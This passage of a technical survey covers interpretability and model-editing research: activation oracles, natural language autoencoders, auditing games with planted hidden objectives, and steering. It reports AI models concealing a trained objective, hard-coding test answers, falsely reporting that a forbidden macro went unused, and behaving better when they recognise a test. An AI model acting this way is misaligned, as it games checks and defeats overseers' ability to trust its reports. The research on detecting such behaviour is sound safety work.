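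Many researchers hoped that SAEs would also beat probes at detecting known properties, since a classifier built from meaningful features might work better on unfamiliar inputs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team deprioritised fundamental SAE research.

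*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) compared probes trained on raw activations with probes trained on SAE features for predicting how two models would use software tools. The raw-activation probes did better on every predictive measure reported for both models. The paper still uses the SAE probes because they let an auditor see which features led to an alarm. That is a fair reason in a field such as finance, where someone has to trace the cause of an alarm, but the alarms are less accurate.

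These comparisons used targets the researchers had chosen in advance, so they don't show whether SAEs are good for discovery. The evidence on that is mixed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that SAEs at first looked promising for spotting poor-quality datasets and misleading correlations, two tasks closer to discovery. They then got similar results with simple methods that used no SAE.

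### Asking another model to describe the activations

SAE features come with short labels that an auditor still has to interpret, but some newer tools produce sentences. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware that this is a test?" *Activation Oracles* (2025), which introduced the name, reports strong performance in auditing games, where researchers hide a behaviour in a model and an auditor tries to find it. The paper also warns that the oracles' answers are unreliable and their confidence is poorly calibrated.

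*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that when researchers pressed for details, the oracles gave confident but invented ones. Many apparent successes could be explained by the oracle paraphrasing the text around an activation, which the auditor could have read directly. Oracles can do this because they learn mostly by predicting that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles trained for one narrow task could match linear probes but never significantly beat them.

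A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to avoid this. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

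‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it tries several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that led to better reconstructions. If a description leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstruction should suffer.

The researchers measure progress by comparing the error with that of a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation:

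fraction of variance explained = 1 − (NLA's error / error of guessing the average)

The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation was still missing from the descriptions.

This objective does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. To look for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary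 meaning of the words.

### What the descriptions found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When the auditors changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions and this test led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

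In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the auditors took to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method for tracing the influence of SAE features also found the precomputed answer.

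The auditors also looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if a grader found signs of this in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside Anthropic were test-aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. A summary on the website Noqta gives rates of about 16% for a test involving destructive coding tasks and 26% for a standard coding benchmark.

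Nobody can check these rates directly against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect them. Steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the rate and steering it away lowered it, while more realistic prompts lowered it or left it about the same. These results support using the rates to compare one test with another, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model recognised a fifth of the tests. Sampling can also miss signs of awareness. On a test of whether the model will commit blackmail, the NLA found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because few of the 50 sampled tokens fell in the relevant passage.

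### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For example, one description named a chronicle that was not mentioned in the text, which was about Korean historical records. False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the start. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's auditors therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and give little weight to a single striking detail.

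They could work out these rules only because anyone can check a claim about the text against the text. There is no similar way to check a claim about what the model was thinking. In one case from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro (a stored sequence of commands) after being told not to, and set a variable stating that it had not used one. The NLA described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. That is plausible, but the verbaliser is a capable language model and may have inferred a likely motive instead of reading one from the activation.

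One way to test such a claim is to edit the description. In a small experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after steering in a random direction, so the description captured something that affected the choice. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

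NLAs also take a lot of compute. They use about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an alternative that takes less compute, the J++ lens. It uses a single fixed linear map at each layer to turn activations into lists of related words. They report that it recovers the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though an auditor has to interpret a word list rather than a sentence.

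### Planting a secret and sending in auditors

The auditors of Opus 4.6 didn't know in advance what there was to find, so nobody can say what they missed. Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden objective themselves. The objective was to score well with reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training. They first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

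Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered most.

Later work with AI agents as auditors suggests that the SAE's training data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an experiment by Bricken and colleagues in which agents succeeded if their SAE had been trained on data that included the documents about the fake study, but failed if it had not. The SAE may have helped partly by letting the agents search for incriminating documents.

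Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a new SAE and an NLA on general text only and gave them to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models, not just that it added chocolate to recipes. Some agents with the NLA succeeded without access to training data, but the SAE did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found a description that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases.

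The success rate was still low, at 12–15% with the NLA and under 3% for the baselines, according to Noqta. The layer also mattered, since an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. When agents had only the documents from the first stage of training, they found the fake study almost at once with an ordinary search, and the NLA gave no benefit.

### AuditBench

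A test with a single planted objective could happen to suit one tool. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, and the one that explicitly penalised confessions worked better.

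An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
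| Continuing from a forced opening, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated behavioural tests | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods. Without the second model to write varied prompts, they were no better than ordinary chat, mostly because the agent seldom used them or used them badly.

Tools that read or change activations helped only on the easiest targets. On models trained with documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Some individual gains were larger. On one of the easier models, the agent detected opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 attempts with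 each of two black-box tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues trace some failures to the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to test cases. The SAE flagged features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. Steering models towards honesty caused a different problem, because they confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. A stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence.

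The benchmark may also make auditing look easier than it is. Training on a narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces in a small part of the model, while a problem that develops gradually in ordinary training might not. On the other hand, some behaviours are hard to find without looking inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which auditors with only black-box access failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

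### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested activation tools on behaviours that no one had planted. In one example, parameter names misled Gemma 3 27B when it read a short piece of code that generates random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

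The researchers collected many such cases, gave each one to an agent along with a proposed change to the prompt, and asked the agent to predict whether the change would affect the behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the behaviour's frequency had shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had shifted by at most 15. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

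None of the tools improved the predictions. This was true for two target models and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to find better prompts and settings for each tool. The tools changed the agents' answers, but they misled about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned the proposed cause and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never connected them. Among changes that did affect the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

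This test involved explaining behaviour rather than finding a hidden objective, so it doesn't contradict the successes in auditing games. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices in a story, and complicated misconduct may leave clearer traces. Karvonen and colleagues also limited the tools to reading the model's internal activity, because an agent that could change the prompt or steer the model could have run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

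But the result weakens a common kind of audit finding. An auditor might report that a model viewed bypassing a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, and a description of activations is poor evidence for that. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, note that most case studies in system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, don't compare the tool's findings with what a careful reader could learn from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the tool added.

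### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a 2025 audit that intervened on the model's internal activity as well as reading it. During training, the model had increasingly remarked that it seemed to be in a test. On 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, it said so more than 80% of the time and took no misaligned actions. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of them. The auditors wanted to know whether the new model was better behaved or just better at spotting tests.

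The auditors trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early training snapshot with the final model. Features labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text" were among those whose activations grew most on various tests of misalignment. For the 100 scenarios, the auditors measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about testing could not explain the growth. The features that grew most also included ones for word fragments and colons in data files, and the auditors had to decide which to pursue.

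They then chose 14 vectors that might represent awareness of testing. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one saying that the assistant was being tested and one saying that it was having a conversation. They subtracted each vector in turn from the model's activations and repeated the tests.

| Test | Responses that mentioned testing, before steering | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
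|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the tempting scenarios, every vector made the model mention testing less often. Most left the misalignment rate at zero or raised it to 1–5%, and the strongest raised it to 8–9%. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete files that incriminated it, while the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unsteered model had not mentioned testing, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had affected its refusal.

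Any large enough change to a model's internal activity might make it misbehave, so the auditors also subtracted ten random SAE features, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones. None of these subtractions produced a misaligned action, which is good evidence that the direction of the change mattered. The evidence is less conclusive for the vectors from paired prompts, because their sizes varied.

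The experiment shows that the original score was 0% partly because the model recognised the tests, but it does not show that the true rate was 8%. That figure came from the most effective of 14 vectors, at a strength the auditors had chosen to produce large effects while keeping the output coherent. Even with a fixed vector, eight or nine failures in 100 prompts would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 4% to 16%. The steered model also differed from the one Anthropic released. Steering may have impaired its reasoning. The vectors may have included something about ethics as well as testing, though the auditors thought this unlikely from the features' labels and the wording of the prompts.

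The experiment also does not show that the model's good behaviour was only an act. Even with the most effective vector, it misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4, and on the sabotage test its rate was far below Sonnet 4's, which was over 40%. Nanda's explanation is that the model showed no misalignment because it recognised the tests, but the system card attributes only part of the improvement to this. When the steered model did misbehave, it mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own. The auditors found no sign that it was trying to fool them. They also searched for deception features that had grown during training and found none, though they called this search "far from airtight".

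The auditors also checked whether the features affected behaviour without steering. The final model mentioned testing so often that too few other responses remained to analyse, so they took 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot and excluded those that mentioned testing. In the rest, the features' activity predicted which responses were misaligned slightly better than chance. Awareness of testing therefore probably affected ordinary behaviour too, but it explained little of the variation between responses. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests, because even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in a contrived scenario would not establish how it behaves in a real one.

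## Changing behaviour by editing weights or steering activations

The auditors who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed the steered model only during their tests. An engineer who edits a model has to give the edited model to other people, so a side effect that hardly matters in an experiment can make the edit useless.

Suppose an engineer wants to edit a language model so that it places the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris. (Researchers often practise on false facts because a model won't have learned them already.) First, the edited model must complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". Second, the edit must carry over to rephrasings, such as "Where would I go to see the Space Needle?", and to consequences, such as which currency a visitor would need. Third, it must not affect anything else, including other facts about Seattle and the model's arithmetic. Papers usually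 call these qualities efficacy or reliability, generalisation, and specificity or locality.

An edit can easily do well on one test in a way that makes it fail another. For example, a model edited to answer "Paris" to every question gives the new fact when asked for it, but gets most other questions wrong. The lender's engineer has the same problem, since an edit that removes racial bias can also make the model worse at judging risk.

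Orgad and colleagues also want an edit to work better than the ordinary alternatives, prompting and fine-tuning (training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour). Many methods that pass the three tests reasonably well do not meet this standard.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the last weight matrix of the feed-forward part as a store of facts. This matrix, W, takes a list of numbers k, called the key, and returns another list v = Wk, called the value. If the key represents "Space Needle", the value contains the model's information about it, including "Seattle".

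To choose a layer, they ran a model on a factual prompt, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually made the model lose the answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation at a time to its original value. Restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name did a lot to bring the answer back. This experiment did not test whether locating a fact this way helps with editing it.

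Their editing method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It needs a key k\* for the subject and a value v\* for the new fact. The key is the average of what the matrix receives at the end of "Space Needle" when various short random texts come before the name. For the value, ROME searches for the list of numbers that makes the model most likely to answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". It then changes the matrix to

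Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. Of all the matrices that return exactly v\* for k\*, the edited matrix has the smallest total squared error on the facts already stored.

A store with keys of only two numbers shows what the formula does. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. The engineer wants the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1). It currently returns (1, 0), so the correction is (−1, 1), and the new matrix is

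Ŵ = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 1 0] = [0 0; 1 1]

with semicolons between the rows. The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it has nothing in common with the edited key. But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the correction and returns (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). If that key stood for another Seattle landmark, the edit might have moved it part of the way to Paris.

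On a standard set of questions, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time, but its edits work in only one direction. Editing the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris doesn't make it mention the Space Needle when asked for a famous landmark in Paris, which would require another edit. ROME also handles one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, inserts thousands together by solving for all their keys and values at once and spreading the changes over several layers.

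### Protecting other facts

As edits accumulate, so do the small disturbances to other keys. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AlphaEdit*, tries to prevent them by restricting the directions in which an edit can change the matrix. It builds a projection matrix P that turns every protected key into zero, and then adds ΔP to the weights instead of the unrestricted update Δ. If K₀ contains the protected keys,

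(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and those keys return what they did before, however large the edit is.

In the two-number store, suppose the engineer protects (0.6, 0.8). The projection is then

P = [0.64 −0.48; −0.48 0.36]

and the smallest permitted update that still gives (1, 0) its new value produces

Ŵ = [0 0.75; 1 0.25]

| Key | Before | After ROME | After protecting (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
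| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The protected key no longer moves, but (0, 1), which ROME left untouched, now does. The cost rises quickly when the protected key resembles the edited one. If the engineer protected (0.96, 0.28) instead, (0, 1) would return about (3.43, −2.43). Protecting both of the other keys would make the edit impossible, because a two-number store has no directions left. (AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, which this example ignores. The penalty limits such damage but can leave an edit short of its target.)

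Real keys contain thousands of numbers, so there is much more room. But Fang and colleagues estimate the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which leave hardly any direction completely unused. They therefore count a direction as free if the protected keys use it very little, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts outside the sample.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. Specificity, measured on facts closely related to the edited ones, fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit. That is better than MEMIT's 51.6%, but still a large drop for a method designed to protect other knowledge.

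*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed these figures, then tested the method under different conditions. After 5,000 edits, the four models tested preferred the new answer only 48–49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. One of them, GPT-J, recovered to 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and nobody has explained why. Llama 3 8B also lost general knowledge and became worse at identifying which requests to refuse.

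The method worked poorly on other models from the start. On Gemma 2 2B, AlphaEdit succeeded in only 45% of cases after 2,000 edits, probably because that model rescales the edited matrix's output before using it, whereas the formula assumes that output stays unchanged. The edited models in the study also produced incoherent text, even when they had excellent scores on individual facts. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't establish whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

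### Why edits look better in papers than in use

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) suspected that the usual tests were too easy. They took questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, edited the model to give the right answers, one at a time, and asked the questions again in the ordinary way. The six methods they tried succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%.

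Harder questions explain little of the gap. When Yang and colleagues kept an older set of questions and changed only how they tested the edits, average success across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8%. The older tests helped the edited model in four ways:

- They used the same prompt for editing and testing, without the instructions that normally surround a question.
- They fed the model the correct answer word by word as it went along. If it got the first word of a name wrong, the test supplied the right one before the model produced the next.
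- They cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so nobody saw a model continue with something false.
- They gave partial credit, so half of a wrong name could count as half right.

Supplying the correct words and cutting off the output inflated the scores most. Both use information that nobody has when asking a real question. They especially inflated the scores of two recent methods, GRACE and WISE, whose edited models often gave the right answer and then added a wrong one. ROME did better, at 58.5%, but simple fine-tuning of the same model reached 61.1%. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%.

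The stricter tests included rephrasings of the edited fact but not its consequences, so even their results don't show whether a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris would tell a visitor to bring euros.

### Constraining what the model can do

AlphaEdit tries to keep a layer's output the same on protected facts. That may be stricter than necessary, because a layer's output can often change without making the model any worse. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, constrain the model's performance directly. They minimise the error on the edits, on the condition that performance on a sample of ordinary text barely changes:

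(θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀) ≤ ε

Here θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after the edit, ε is the permitted damage, and H measures how sharply performance gets worse as the weights move in each direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, and changing them by a and b increases its error on ordinary text by 100a² + 0.01b². Changing the first weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the error, while the same change to the second adds 0.0001. CrispEdit would therefore change almost only the second weight. In a large model, it uses Wikipedia text to estimate which directions of weight change barely increase the error. It then fine-tunes the model on the new facts, removing the part of each step that points in any other direction.

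Ikram and colleagues tested 3,000 edits on Llama 3 8B using the stricter evaluation. The table shows their results for one of three sets of facts. Accuracy is the share of answers that another language model judged correct, and the last column is the edited model's score on school arithmetic problems.

| Method | Accuracy in question-and-answer format | Same format, reworded question | Without the format | Arithmetic |
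|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 73.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 60.6% | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 43.1% | 9.9% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning one well-chosen layer | 69.5% | 59.7% | 25.2% | 75.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.0% | 57.4% | 76.0% |

MEMIT's edits broke the model. With AlphaEdit, the model learned most of the facts but lost more than a third of its arithmetic score. CrispEdit did better on both measures and took four minutes, compared with more than seven hours for AlphaEdit. Part of its advantage comes from adding all the facts at once. A version that added them in successive batches, as AlphaEdit did, scored 71.1% in the first column and 74.0% on arithmetic.

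CrispEdit isn't always the most accurate method. On a set of facts from Wikipedia, models edited with AlphaEdit answered 73.9% of questions correctly without the question-and-answer format, compared with 28.4% for CrispEdit. Every method in the table lost some accuracy when the wording changed, so none of them gives the model a fact it can use reliably in every conversation.

CrispEdit, the best performer, also needs strikingly little interpretability. It changes the same kind of matrix as ROME but doesn't require finding the key that represents the Space Needle, so it is closer to careful fine-tuning than to looking up a fact and rewriting it.

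### Erasing a concept

Sometimes an engineer wants a model to lose a whole subject. The example of concept erasure in Barez and colleagues' survey is PISCES, which uses an SAE to take apart the values stored in a model's weights. Suppose the engineer wants to erase baseball, and the SAE describes one stored value as

v ≈ 3 × baseball + 2 × summer + 1 × statistics

where each word stands for the direction of a feature. PISCES finds the features that belong to the concept, removes their contribution and writes the result back into the weights. This value would keep only the parts for summer and statistics. After the engineer has done the same for every value with a baseball component, the layer should no longer supply information about baseball, but it should still supply information about hot weather and averages.

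The three tests apply here too. The model should fail direct questions about baseball and indirect ones, such as what a shortstop does, while still answering questions about cricket. (Whether it has lost the knowledge or merely stopped expressing it is another matter.)

The result depends on choosing the right features, and their published labels are often a poor guide. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and mostly inactive on others. When they strengthened these features, the model wrote about the labelled topic much more reliably than it did with features carrying the standard labels. This is only indirect evidence about erasure, because they were adding topics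 rather than erasing them, but it suggests that someone relying on the standard labels could easily remove the wrong thing. Even good labels wouldn't help if the SAE had no feature for the concept, or if facts about baseball were spread over features that seem to be about something else.

### Steering

A steering vector is much easier to make than a weight edit. The usual kind compares activations at one layer on responses that show some quality and responses that don't:

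z = average activation with the quality − average activation without it

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses 48 responses of each kind per concept and scales the resulting vector to a length of one. The engineer then adds a multiple of it to each activation h:

h′ = h + αz

The engineer has to choose the layer and the strength α. Middle layers usually work best, but there is no reliable formula for the strength. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each SAE feature and generated 20 responses at each strength.

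Steering fails if the push is too weak to change the output or so strong that it ruins the text. If the activation h is (2, 4) and the steering vector z is (1, 0), a strength of 2 gives (4, 4), which keeps most of the original information. A strength of 50 gives (52, 4), and later layers receive almost the same activation whatever the model was reading. The output may then repeat one phrase or become gibberish. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in products than in research.

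In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) suggest why steering damages text more than prompting does. They took responses that a model had written under an instruction to flatter the user, and ran the model over the same text with and without the instruction to measure its effect on the activations. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering adds a vector at the same strength at every token.

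### AxBench and the 2026 results

In 2025 Wu and colleagues published AxBench, which compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the same task. The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for use of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The score is the harmonic mean

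3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

so a response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A model can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" forever.

The table gives scores for two Gemma 2 models on 500 concepts each. Most of the scores come from the original benchmark, and the last two rows show later methods.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
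|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not reported |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| HyperSteer (2025) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's best method (2026) | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The original results were embarrassing for interpretability researchers because the two methods most closely tied to understanding the model, the difference of averages and SAE features, came last by a wide margin. Asking the model in plain English worked best. Only the trained vector competed with fine-tuning, narrowly beating LoRA on the larger model.

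The 2026 results change the top of this ranking. Heyman and Vandeputte train their interventions to reproduce the effect of a successful prompt. The intervention calculates its own strength at each token:

h′ = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × z

Each layer has its own w, b and z, and training adjusts all of them together to bring the model's activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces. The result outperforms the prompt on both Gemma models, though the smaller model's responses are less relevant to the instruction.

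In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) beat prompting on two models in another way. They train the vector and its strength together, which avoids searching for a good strength afterwards. They add the vector at only a few tokens, which on their largest model are the first two and last two of the prompt. Their method scored 0.803 on Gemma 2 2B, where prompting scored 0.698 (they used a different set of concepts from the one in the table). It scored 1.102 on Qwen2.5 32B, against 1.060 for prompting, but only 0.905 on Gemma 2 9B, against 1.075.

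Results with SAE features have also improved. Jørgensen and Hansen used better labels and chose a separate strength for each feature, which brought the results close to LoRA's, though still behind prompting. The features' scores on the original benchmark were therefore partly due to bad labels.

These results show that steering can beat prompting at this task, but only with a vector trained for the purpose. The simple difference of averages still does worse than prompting. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, wrote the benchmark's prompts, and the margins over prompting are small enough that better prompts might reverse them. All of these tests used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which follow instructions far less well than the best models of late 2026.

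### What steering does to the rest of the model

A high AxBench score is weak evidence about side effects, because the benchmark's instructions are short and fairly easy. Bao and colleagues therefore gave steered models school arithmetic problems in prompts of about 1,000 tokens. They counted how many problems the models solved and rated how well the models still worked in the concept, using the same scale from 0 to 2.

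| Method | Gemma 2 9B: problems solved | Gemma 2 9B: steering score | Qwen2.5 32B: problems solved | Qwen2.5 32B: steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | – | 97.0% | – |
| Prompt | 88.6% | 1.33 | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector at every token | 4.2% | 0.75 | 6.9% | 0.90 |
| Vector at a few prompt tokens | 66.8% | 0.58 | 79.2% | 1.08 |

Models prompted to mention a bridge while doing arithmetic made a few more mistakes, as one would probably expect. Applying the steering vector at every token left both models almost unable to do arithmetic. Limiting the vector to a few tokens prevented most of the damage, but on Gemma 2 9B its effect faded in the long prompts, and the steering score fell from 0.905 on ordinary instructions to 0.58. Testing only on short requests would not have revealed this drop.

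When Bao and colleagues added user requests to avoid the concept, prompting became the weakest method, and steering vectors were better at overriding the requests. The vectors that overrode them most reliably were applied at full strength to every token, but these also damaged arithmetic performance the most. Reducing their strength preserved some of that performance but made the vectors easier to override.

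Steering that works in one model can also fail in another. Tripathy and Buckmann's race-related vectors reversed lending decisions in Gemma 3 but had no reliable effect in Llama 3.1.

### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues developed an automated way to make steering vectors for character traits such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts. Given a description of the trait, a language model writes questions, five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The model under study answers each of 20 training questions ten times under every instruction, which gives 1,000 responses with the trait encouraged and 1,000 with it discouraged. A second model discards responses that don't show the intended behaviour or don't make sense. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups.

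Heyman and Vandeputte compared these vectors with prompts on three traits: flattery, fabrication and malice. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each vector until the steered responses were as coherent as the prompted ones, then scored how strongly the responses showed each trait from 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
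| Persona vector at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's best method | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

When they allowed less coherent text, the scores for the ordinary persona vectors rose to between 46 and 75. This is the same trade-off between strength and fluency, and it would not show up in a study that reported only the strength of the trait.

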